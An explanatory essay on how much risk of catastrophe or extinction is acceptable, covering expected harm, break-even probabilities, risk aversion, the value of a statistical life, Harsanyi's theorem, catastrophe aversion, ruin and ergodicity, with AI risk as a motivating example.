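# How Much Risk of Catastrophe Is Acceptable: Expected-Harm Thresholds for One Person and for Humanity

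## Expected harm, thresholds and the units they come in

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger people will tolerate in exchange for a hazardous activity's benefits. Aviation authorities routinely set limits on how often a vital system may fail, and surgeons and patients agree that an operation is worth its dangers. A few decisions have had far higher stakes. Physicists in the 1940s asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and others asked around 2000 whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. AI companies and governments now face a similar question about machines that might escape human control. Somebody has to judge what chance of disaster is low enough to go ahead. The people who have proposed an answer disagree enormously, but they mostly use the same few tools from economics and safety engineering.

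### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all outcomes. If a factory has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, its expected harm is one death a year, although in most years nobody dies. The physicist Adrian Kent applied this calculation to human extinction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Other physicists had argued that the chance of a new American collider destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million. With 6 billion people then alive, a probability of exactly one in fifty million meant 120 expected deaths, although the most likely number by far was zero.

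Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply so small a probability by the world's population. Kent replied that the size of a loss has to count somehow, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a dollar is plainly better than the same chance of losing a million. He also thought it clear that the collider would not have been approved if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Extending that judgment to the collider's risk requires assuming that society does not prefer a gamble to a sure loss of the same average size, and that it counts the deaths of many people as at least that many times as bad as one death. Both assumptions can be disputed, but someone who finds the multiplication absurd ought to say which one is wrong.

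Multiplying probability by loss matters most for tail risk, a very unlikely outcome whose loss is so large that it can dominate the expected harm. Suppose the factory also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing something that kills all 8 billion people now alive. That adds 8,000 expected deaths a year to the one from ordinary accidents. An inspector who watched the factory for a century would probably see about ten accidents and no such release, even though the release accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

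Catastrophe also differs from extinction. Covid-19 was a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that it killed more than 7 million people, which is roughly one person in a thousand. Extinction would kill everyone and rule out future generations. If we count only immediate deaths, an event that kills 99.9% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Kent asked whether extinction is nevertheless far worse, and pointed out that anyone who thinks so must place a high value on future lives.

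### A limit and a break-even point

A risk threshold, in its simplest form, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm above which an activity may not go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use one. A company estimates the risk of a planned activity and compares the estimate with a limit set beforehand. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. The limit is set in advance because a company that has already built a product has a strong incentive to judge its risk tolerable.

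For AI, the estimates are so unreliable that companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to give usable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. Testers can check for an ability more easily than they can estimate deaths, but ability is only a rough guide to harm because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the system and how well society has prepared.

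A risk threshold mentions only harm. Benefits come in when somebody decides where to put it, and the simplest way to bring them in is to work out the break-even probability, the chance of disaster at which expected losses exactly cancel expected gains. Let G be the gain if all goes well, L the loss if it does not, and p the chance of disaster. Going ahead then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

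Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

p* = G / (G + L).

Below p* the gamble gains on average, and above it the gamble loses.

Suppose a patient with 40 years left to live is offered an operation that will either add 20 years, for a total of 60, or kill them. The gain is 20 and the loss is 40, so p* is 20/60, or 33%. If the operation added only one year, p* would be about 2.4%, and if it added 40 years, p* would be 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses the same figures of 40 and 60 years for one version of a choice about AI, and likens building AI far beyond human ability to risky heart surgery. The patient in that comparison has a small chance of dying on any given day without the operation, and a much larger chance of dying during it.

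A 33% risk looks startlingly high for a sensible person to accept, partly because the formula compares operating now only with never operating. A patient who can wait a year for a better surgeon may reasonably refuse an operation today even if its risk is well below break-even. The formula also values every year of life equally, which most people do not.

A risk can pass the break-even test without being small. Kent insists that benefits may justify a risk, but that no cost-benefit analysis can show the risk was negligible. Calling an experiment "safe" is therefore a different claim from calling it "worth it", and requires different evidence.

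### Per hour, per year, per decision

The patient's 33% applies to one operation. Most published limits apply to a period of time or amount of use, and they can't be interpreted without their units. Koessler and colleagues quote two limits from regulated industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year (one year of running one plant). Because the units differ, comparing the two numbers doesn't show which limit is stricter.

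To convert a limit, start from the chance of getting through. If each period carries a chance p of disaster, the chance of surviving one period is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n periods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is close to n times p while the total stays small. Someone who lived for 70 years beside a plant at the British limit would run a risk of about 0.7%. If a fleet of aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of a particular fatal failure, the chance of at least one such failure each year would be about 5%.

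For larger risks, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years overstates the total. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, not 100%, and to about 33% over 40 years. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives the same one-in-three chance of human extinction for a technology that carries a 1% annual extinction risk and is used for 40 years. A reader told only the annual figure will form a very different impression of the same policy from one told the 40-year total.

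Specialists get this wrong too. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the collider covered its planned ten-year life. The physicists who derived it added that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", RHIC being the collider's name. As Kent points out, the bound gives no such assurance. Five hundred million years is 50 million runs of ten years, and a risk at the bound in every run would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth somewhere along the way. (The bound was a ceiling on what the evidence could rule out. The true risk may well have been zero.)

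The conversion assumes that the risk in each period is independent and the same. Sometimes, though, the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as whether a machine can cause the disaster at all. In that case the first use may carry most of the risk, and each safe year is some evidence that the machine is harmless. Multiplying an annual figure by the number of years would then overstate the total risk.

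The unit of a risk limit includes the type of harm as well as the period of time. The British nuclear limit concerns the death of one person, while the American aviation limit concerns the loss of an aircraft with everyone on board. To compare them, we need to convert both to annual risks and account for the number of people who would die in each event.

### Risk aversion

Suppose a coin flip would double a person's remaining years on heads and kill them at once on tails. The gain equals the loss, so the break-even probability of death is 50%, which is exactly the coin's risk. Yet few people would take the bet, as Bostrom remarks, and some would refuse even with $10,000 added for heads. They are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome.

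Economists represent this with a curve of utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. The curve rises with income or years of life, but it is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises. Going from 10 years of life to 20 adds more utility than going from 50 to 60. In a gamble where a person could gain or lose the same amount, the loss would therefore lower utility more than the gain would raise it.

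The standard formula for the curve is

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is the amount of income, consumption or life, and gamma (γ) sets how fast the curve bends. At γ = 0 it is a straight line, and the person cares only about averages. At γ = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of c takes its place, so that every doubling is worth the same.

A survey question makes gamma more concrete. In 1992 the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people, asked respondents to imagine choosing between a secure job that paid their current income for life and one that was equally likely to double that income or cut it by a third. Those who chose the risky job were then asked whether they would still take it if the possible cut were a half, and those who refused were asked whether they would accept a cut of 20%. By the formula, a person who is indifferent between the jobs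 when the possible cut is a half has a gamma of 1. Someone indifferent at a third has a gamma of 2, and someone indifferent at 20% has a gamma of nearly 4. From 1998 the question was reworded so that respondents had to change jobs in either case, because some of those who refused the first version may have disliked leaving their current job rather than the risk.

Estimates of gamma vary widely. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to favour striking results. The corrected estimates averaged 1 in economics studies and between 2 and 7 in finance studies. The difference matters because utility rises without limit as people get richer if gamma is 1 or less, but has an upper limit if gamma is above 1. Jones stresses that even infinite consumption would not take anyone past that limit.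 With a gamma of 2, doubling a person's income takes them halfway from their current utility to the maximum that money could give them. Such a person has little reason to risk their life to become a hundred times richer.

These figures describe income, and years of life may follow a different curve. Bostrom uses a gamma of 0.26 for quality-adjusted years of life, which he calls typical of the health-economics literature. For the patient with 40 years left, this lowers the break-even risk of the 20-year operation from 33% to about 26%, and the patient would clearly refuse the coin flip. This correction may be too small. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* (2025), which used a questionnaire for patients and staff, found that people were more cautious about their health than about money, which fits badly with a lower gamma for health. With a gamma of 1 or more,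 the plain formula also gives zero years a utility of minus infinity, so a person would refuse any chance of death whatever the reward. Economists who model fatal risks therefore give death a utility of zero and add a constant to the value of being alive.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk

That constant usually comes from the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the idea with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This is not a price anyone has put on a particular person's certain death, and the EPA warns against reading it that way. The figure that now accompanies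 the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is somewhat higher, at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Economists can use the figure to weigh deaths against economic growth. Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old American has left and gets about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones later applied the same value to catastrophe, reasoning that avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

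That last step extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the EPA deals with changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and 1% is ten times larger. As the risk grows, the amount people can pay to avoid it is increasingly limited by their wealth, while the amount they would demand to accept it may have no limit. The $100,000 is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a price.

### One per cent of everyone

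A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. For a 2% risk, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (2023) calculates about 160 million, four times the population of Canada. No government would knowingly approve a project that was certain to kill 80 million people. Yet many patients accept a 1% risk of dying from an operation that would extend their lives, and the patient with 20 years to gain would break even at a 33% risk.

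The break-even formula does not resolve the conflict. If everyone on Earth stands to gain 20 years or lose 40, G and L both grow eight-billion-fold, the population cancels out, and p* is still 33%. Counting expected deaths does not help either, because a 1% risk of death gives 80 million expected deaths whether 8 billion people each have a separate operation or all live or die together.

Proposed limits differ by about fifteen orders of magnitude. Kent argued that the chance of catastrophe should be far below one in a quadrillion per year. Bostrom counts only the remaining years of people now alive, and in his simplest model a single decision to launch superintelligent AI would lengthen lives on average at any risk below 97%.

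## Independent risks and shared risks with the same expected deaths

To see whether it should matter that people die together rather than separately, imagine two worlds of 8 billion people each. In the first, each person has an independent 1% risk of death. About 80 million people will die, and the total is very predictable because there are so many separate risks. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is the square root of 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 9,000. In the second world, a single event has a 1% chance of killing everyone, so the expected number of deaths is also 80 million, but probably nobody will die.

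Each person's risk and the expected deaths are the same in both worlds, so people who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either. It is less obvious whether a government choosing for them should also be indifferent.

Someone who favors the first world is catastrophe-averse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines a catastrophe-averse person as one who, given two risks with the same expected deaths, prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. The second world is the worst by this standard because an all-or-nothing risk has the widest possible spread. The definition considers only the number of deaths, not who dies or how. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the two worlds as equally bad because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life.

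### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes catastrophe aversion surprisingly hard to defend. Mongin (1994) counts it among the most fascinating early results of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up.
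2. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, with a utility function of its own. The premise leaves open what that function values.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. An example that Rheinberger and Treich adapt from the economist Peter Diamond helps show why. It involves two people, and a coin toss decides who lives.

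| Situation | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann and Bob live | Ann and Bob die |
| B | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann dies, Bob lives |
| C | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |

Ann has a 50% chance of living in A and in B, and so does Bob. If each cares only about their own survival, both are indifferent between A and B, so by the third premise society is indifferent as well. Write W for society's utility. By the second premise,

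½ W(both live) + ½ W(neither lives) = ½ W(only Ann lives) + ½ W(only Bob lives).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

W(both live) − W(only Ann lives) = W(only Bob lives) − W(neither lives).

Bob's survival therefore adds the same amount to society's utility whether Ann is alive or dead. Extending the argument to more people and more outcomes gives the weighted sum. The expected value of this sum depends only on each person's own chances, not on the correlation between people's fates.

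Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. A utility function that describes how someone chooses among gambles may be a poor measure of how well their life goes. This dispute matters a great deal for what the sum of utilities means, but whichever side is right, the sum does not depend on whether people's risks are correlated.

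The third premise alone implies that society must be indifferent between the two worlds, because everyone is indifferent between a separate 1% risk and a shared one. Rejecting only the first or second premise can't change that. Anyone who wants society to avoid the shared risk must either override people's unanimous indifference or argue that they were never indifferent, because they care about something besides their own odds.

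### Judging prospects and judging outcomes

Most critics of Harsanyi have worried more about inequality than catastrophe. A sum of utilities doesn't depend on how equally people share them, so Harsanyi's society would be indifferent between B and C. Diamond objected in 1967 that B is better because it gives Bob a fair chance, while C condemns him in advance.

Diamond's view is ex ante. It compares people's prospects before the outcome is known and counts equal prospects as better. It keeps the unanimity premise but drops the requirement that social preferences follow expected utility theory. The view distinguishes B from C but not A from B, because Ann and Bob have the same prospects in A and B, so ex ante views are neutral about catastrophe.

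Views that consider only each person's prospects also have an odd consequence, which Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates with climate change. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse, and either way the resulting distribution will be much worse than today's. If nobody knows which will happen, each person's expected welfare may not fall. Someone who holds such a view would then have to call the change harmless, even though they are certain to regret it.

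On an ex post view, we judge how the whole population fares in each possible outcome, and then average over the outcomes. Fleurbaey favours a rule of this kind. For each outcome, we find the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then we take the expected value of that level. Because inequality makes an outcome worse, this level is below average welfare whenever some people do better than others.

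To apply the rule to the two worlds, we can give survivors a welfare of 1 and people who die a welfare of 0. One way to penalise inequality is to calculate the equal level by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. In the first world, almost exactly 99% of people survive, so the equal level is about 0.99², or 0.9801. In the second, there is a 99% chance that everyone survives and a 1% chance that everyone dies, so the expected equal level is 0.99. Under this rule the shared risk is better, and it would have to rise to 1.99% for the two worlds to be equally bad.

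This is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Fleurbaey accepts the result and calls the appeal of "catastrophe avoidance" an illusion. On this view, people who share a fate resemble one person taking a risk, and society should be exactly as cautious as they are. Separate risks deserve more caution because they are sure to leave some people much worse off than others. Everyone may accept such a risk beforehand, but only because they don't know who will lose, and Fleurbaey gives less weight to agreement based on that ignorance.

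The rule also has a drawback. Whether Ann should take a risk can depend on how well off Bob is, even if the risk doesn't affect him. If the rule were applied to all of history, a decision today would depend on how well people lived centuries ago.

Other ex post rules do produce catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich describe one, proposed by Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber in 2008, under which each additional survivor adds less value than the one before. If the first survivor is worth 1 and the second 0.8, then A, with an even chance of two survivors or none, is worth half of 1.8, or 0.9. B is worth 1, because one person survives in either case. But it is hard to see why Bob's life should be worth less because Ann is still alive, so the reason for catastrophe aversion would have to be something else about losing everyone.

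### Paying for caution in lives

Suppose a country can afford only one of two safety programmes. The first would end routine accidents that reliably kill 100 people a year. The second would remove a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster that kills 10,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. A planner who wants to save as many lives as possible will choose the first.

Suppose the planner is catastrophe-averse and measures harm by the square of the death toll. Leaving the routine accidents in place then does 100², or 10,000, units of harm, while leaving the disaster risk does 10,000² ÷ 1,000, or 100,000. The planner therefore removes the disaster risk and lets the routine accidents continue, which means 90 more expected deaths every year than the opposite choice. Raising the death toll to any power above 1.5 leads to the same decision. Some regulators use a milder weighting of this kind in F–N lines,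 which limit how often accidents may kill many people.

By the squared measure, a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as a separate 10% risk for each of them. The planner would accept the near-certainty of about 800 million deaths to avoid a gamble with 80 million expected deaths. With a power of 1.2 instead of 2, the shared 1% risk is as bad as separate risks of about 2.2%, or about 172 million deaths.

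A defender could reply that all risk aversion means accepting a worse average result. People who buy insurance, for example, expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. But insurance protects its buyers from a bad outcome, whereas the planner's caution protects nobody in either world. It raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 10%, and all 8 billion people would vote against the exchange if they cared only about surviving. I see no easy way to defend an aversion that counts only deaths against this objection.

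### Spreading a risk fairly

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose two workers have a dangerous job to do. If one does all of it, that worker has a 20% risk of death and the other has none. If they split it, each has an independent risk of 10%. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way, but splitting the job shares the risk equally and creates a 1% chance that both workers die.

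| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker takes all the risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| The workers split the risk | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Splitting the job is fairer, but it creates a 1% chance that both workers die. A planner who judges two deaths in one accident more than twice as bad as one death will give the whole job to one worker. Anyone who ranks the options only by the number of deaths and prefers to split the job must think two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Keeney proved more generally that a preference for balancing individual risks implies a willingness to gamble with the number of deaths.

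Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent. The conflict is therefore sharpest where somebody decides who will be exposed, as with workers at a plant or residents near a waste site. It has less force against avoiding a shared risk to all of humanity. Everyone has the same 1% risk in both worlds, so a planner can choose the first without singling anyone out beforehand. (Once the deaths have happened, of course, the first world is very unequal, which is Fleurbaey's reason for ranking it lower.)

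### Caution on behalf of strangers

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding up utilities. If you had to choose between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being any member, and you maximised expected utility, you would choose the society with the highest average utility.

Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) drops that last condition. Buchak thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, and that people can reasonably differ in how much more. To decide how cautious to be behind the veil, Buchak considers how we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know.

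Suppose an acquaintance hurts a shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance. In general, she thinks that when you choose for someone else, you should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, unless you know that the person would choose differently. Behind the veil of ignorance, this principle gives extra weight to whoever is worse off.

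Buchak's principle doesn't distinguish between the two worlds. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 8 billion people has a 1% chance of dying in each. They may treat that 1% as if it were 2%, but they will do so in both worlds. The principle supports caution whenever one person chooses for others, whether the risk is shared or separate. It might still explain part of the difference between the patient's case and humanity's. A patient can consent to surgery because they know their own attitude to risk, but whoever chooses a shared risk for 8 billion people cannot know all of their attitudes.

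Buchak's 2017 argument excludes cases in which a policy's results are themselves uncertain. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) considers such a case and argues for giving more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences while still giving some to the better ones. If a planner gives this extra weight to outcomes for society as a whole, the shared risk looks worse than the independent risks because its worst outcome is much worse.

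*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020) shows how that can go wrong. Two policies affect two people, Cat and Dan, and a coin flip determines the outcome of each policy. The first policy gives Cat a welfare of 20 or 50, and Dan 20 or 10. The second gives Cat 20 or 60, and Dan 15 or 20. Both should prefer the second, however cautious they are, because it raises Cat's better outcome from 50 to 60 and Dan's worse outcome from 10 to 15, while their other outcomes stay at 20.

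Suppose, though, that the planner gives three-quarters of the weight to whoever is worse off. The first policy is then worth 20 however the coin lands, and the second is worth either 16.25 or 30. If the planner also gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse result of the coin toss, the second policy is worth about 19.7, so the planner prefers the first. This avoids a risk that, as Nebel puts it, society faces but no individual does. Catastrophe aversion has the same problem, as described above.

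Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticizes Buchak's argument on other grounds, rejecting the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

### Why numbers bring safety only sometimes

Another reason to fear shared risks is that people cannot pool them. Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) showed that the usual explanation of pooling, safety in numbers, is only partly right. At lunch, Samuelson offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One refused because the pain of losing $100 would outweigh the pleasure of winning $200, but offered to accept 100 such bets in a row.

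Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse the series of 100. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, they would rather skip the last one, so a series of 100 is no better for them than a series of 99. The same argument applies to the 99th toss, and so on down to no bets at all. The colleague's reasoning is tempting because the chance of losing money overall in 100 tosses is well below 1%, but the most that one could lose rises from $100 to $10,000.

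The theorem is narrower than it may sound. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series could be worth taking if winning made a person more willing to accept single bets. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks* and argued that a person can accept a long run of good bets, consistently with expected utility, even if they would reject each bet alone.

Samuelson explained that insurance works by dividing risks among more people. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. If it doubles the number of its owners too, the largest loss per owner stays the same and becomes less likely. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2, which would almost certainly have made a profit, with at most $100 to lose.

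In the first of the two worlds, this kind of division works extremely well. If everyone pays $1,000 into a fund that gives $100,000 to the family of each person who dies, the fund collects $8 trillion and its expected payout is the same. The actual number of deaths would typically differ from the expected number by about 9,000, which would cost or save each member about 11 cents. In the second world the fund is useless, because there are either no deaths to compensate or no survivors to pay.

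Most real catastrophes fall between these extremes. In a third world, an event has a 2% chance of killing a random half of humanity. Each person's risk is again 1% and expected deaths are again 80 million, but if the event happens, the fund will owe fifty times as much as it has collected.

Whether a risk to income is worth taking can depend on whether people can pool it. Under the utility formula with a gamma of 2, a person should refuse a gamble that is equally likely to double their income or cut it in half. But if millions of people took the gamble independently and agreed to share the proceeds, each would almost certainly get a raise of about 25%, so they should all accept. If a single coin toss decided the outcome for everyone, they would all win or lose together and pooling would not help, so society should refuse. This difference is consistent with Harsanyi's premises, because pooling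 improves each person's own prospects.

This argument is limited because people cannot share out years of life. The fund in the first world supports widows and orphans, but every member still has the same 1% risk of dying. Economists often model a catastrophe as if humanity were a single person with a single income. That model fairly represents a risk people cannot pool, and under it society is as cautious as its members but no more cautious.

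### What survivors lose

So far each death has counted separately, but the harm a disaster does to survivors can grow much faster than the death toll. In an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems, each with 200 expected deaths. One will kill 200 people for certain, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

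Institutions are a large part of the reason. Rheinberger and Treich point out that courts might not function after a major asteroid impact. Survivors would also depend on hospitals and food supplies that take many people to maintain. In the third hypothetical world, where half of humanity may die, each person has a 1% chance of being killed and another 1% chance of surviving into the aftermath. If life after the collapse were worth half as much as life before it, that second chance would be as bad as an extra 0.5% risk of death. Everyone would then prefer any independent risk of death below 1.5% to the shared risk. A government could share that preference for its citizens' sake, without any special aversion to large death tolls.

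The same reasoning explains why the American president and vice president don't travel together. If each flight had a 1% chance of crashing, taking separate planes would raise the chance of losing at least one of them from 1% to 1.99%. But it would cut the chance of losing both from 1% to 0.01%, and the government can replace one leader much more easily than two.

Families, by contrast, have reason to share a risk. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined four relatives who must fly when one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. Each has a 25% chance of being on the defective plane whether they fly together or separately. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all survive and a 25% chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought society should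 encourage them to take the same plane.

Extinction resembles the family's flight more than the president's. A disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors to live without courts or mourn their relatives, so the harm to survivors must be greatest somewhere short of extinction. That harm is a strong reason to fear the third world, but no reason to fear the second more than the first. If the death of everyone is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, the additional loss must be something other than harm to survivors. People may care whether their children, their culture or humanity will outlast them, in which case they were never indifferent between the first two worlds. Fleurbaey suspects that people's intuition against shared risks comes from worry about later generations, who could not exist if everyone alive now died.

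## Repeated gambles, permanent loss and future people

A person's life is short and will end anyway, which limits how much they can lose from any gamble. Someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, and who takes on a 1% risk of death every year, can still expect to live for about 33 of them, a loss of less than a fifth. Humanity has no fixed lifespan. If it could otherwise last a billion years, a 1% annual risk of extinction would cut its expected future to about a century, eliminating nearly all of it.

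Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out extra caution on these grounds, because it covers a fixed group of people and adds up only their possible gains and losses.

### Ruin

A rule that lets regulators approve any project with a 1% or lower risk of causing a global catastrophe can still allow a high total risk. If 100 projects go ahead under this rule, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th project.

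Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) build a rule for public policy on this arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define ruin as a loss from which nobody can recover, as when a gambler loses everything. Someone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Lowering the risk to one in ten thousand per exposure only delays this, since the cumulative probability still passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, and that anyone who proposes an activity that might cause global ruin should have to show with near certainty that it is safe.

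They apply this only to harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone. Farmers can decide for themselves whether to risk their farms, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for local accidents. They think the potential harm from nuclear energy is comparatively limited, but they would severely restrict genetically modified crops.

The theorem that ruin is eventually certain holds only if the exposures go on forever and the risk does not shrink too quickly, so it is a weak argument for never taking the risk. If the first project carries a 1% risk of ruin and each later project carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many projects follow.

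Taleb and colleagues also argue that extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But then risks of one in ten and one in a quadrillion are equally bad, because both have infinite expected harm. Doing nothing also has infinite expected harm, since an asteroid might kill everyone while we refuse to develop the technology to deflect it. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that some risks are practically zero, because life has survived 3 billion years of natural variation. That is sensible, but it sets a threshold, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Treating extinction as a very large but finite loss avoids these problems and still supports a great deal of caution.

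### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters gives a different account of why repetition matters in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). He considers a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss, but a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth. If many people each started with $1,000 and tossed 100 times, their average wealth would be about $131,500. A player with 50 heads and 50 tails would have about $5. Only 14% of players would finish ahead, and a few enormous winners would account for the high average.

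A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters accuses economists of ignoring the difference between the two averages, as if a gambler could pool winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. He recommends maximising the rate at which wealth grows over time, which means maximising the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth. Economists use the same logarithmic curve for a person with a gamma of 1, but Peters derives it from the gambler's circumstances instead of their attitude to risk.

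The argument seems to suit extinction, since there is only one humanity. But a gamma of 1 gives total loss a utility of minus infinity, so the growth rule would forbid any chance of extinction. This makes it as strict as Taleb's rule, and it has the same problem with asteroids.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory ranks the options open to one person, who may choose only once. The theory doesn't require parallel universes or anyone to receive the average.

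They also describe a case in which the growth rule is a terrible guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, so they are certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying their wealth by 10, and otherwise divides it by 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. Process B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But average growth per round, counted in powers of ten, is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so a person who followed the growth rule would choose A.

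Peters cites an experiment in Copenhagen in which people made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for a share of their wealth. They were more cautious with the second kind, as the growth rule predicts. Doctor and colleagues think people may simply have found those gambles harder to judge. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Ford and Kay argued that no general theory of such choices can leave out psychology. Peters and several co-authors replied that their theory had made different and better predictions than expected utility. Whoever is right, an experiment on betting money is little help in deciding how much risk of extinction to accept.

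The economist Tyler Cowen asked the philosopher William MacAskill about a game in which each round has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. The essay *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* describes a simulation in which 500 worlds played repeatedly, and the last one ended after 59 rounds. A planner who cares only about expected happiness would still keep playing, because each round multiplies it by 1.8.

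Several readers of the essay replied that the argument shows a problem with ignoring risk, not with utility theory. They are right, but a little risk aversion is not enough. If utility is the square root of happiness, each round multiplies expected utility by 0.9 × √2, or 1.27, and the planner still never stops. If utility instead has an upper limit, the planner does stop. For example, if happiness h has a utility of h/(1 + h) and starts at 1, the planner would play two rounds, with a 19% total risk of ending the world, and be indifferent about a third before stopping. Utility theory can therefore justify stopping when a loss would be permanent, but the stopping point depends on how much better the world could get, which the mathematics of repeated bets cannot settle.

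### A budget for all decisions

The example of the 100 projects is a reason to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each decision. To keep the total below 10%, each project could carry a risk of only about 0.1%. To keep it below 1%, each could carry only about one in 10,000. If scientists then proposed another 900 projects, these limits would have to be ten times lower. We therefore need a rough estimate of the number of decisions to know how much total risk a limit per decision allows.

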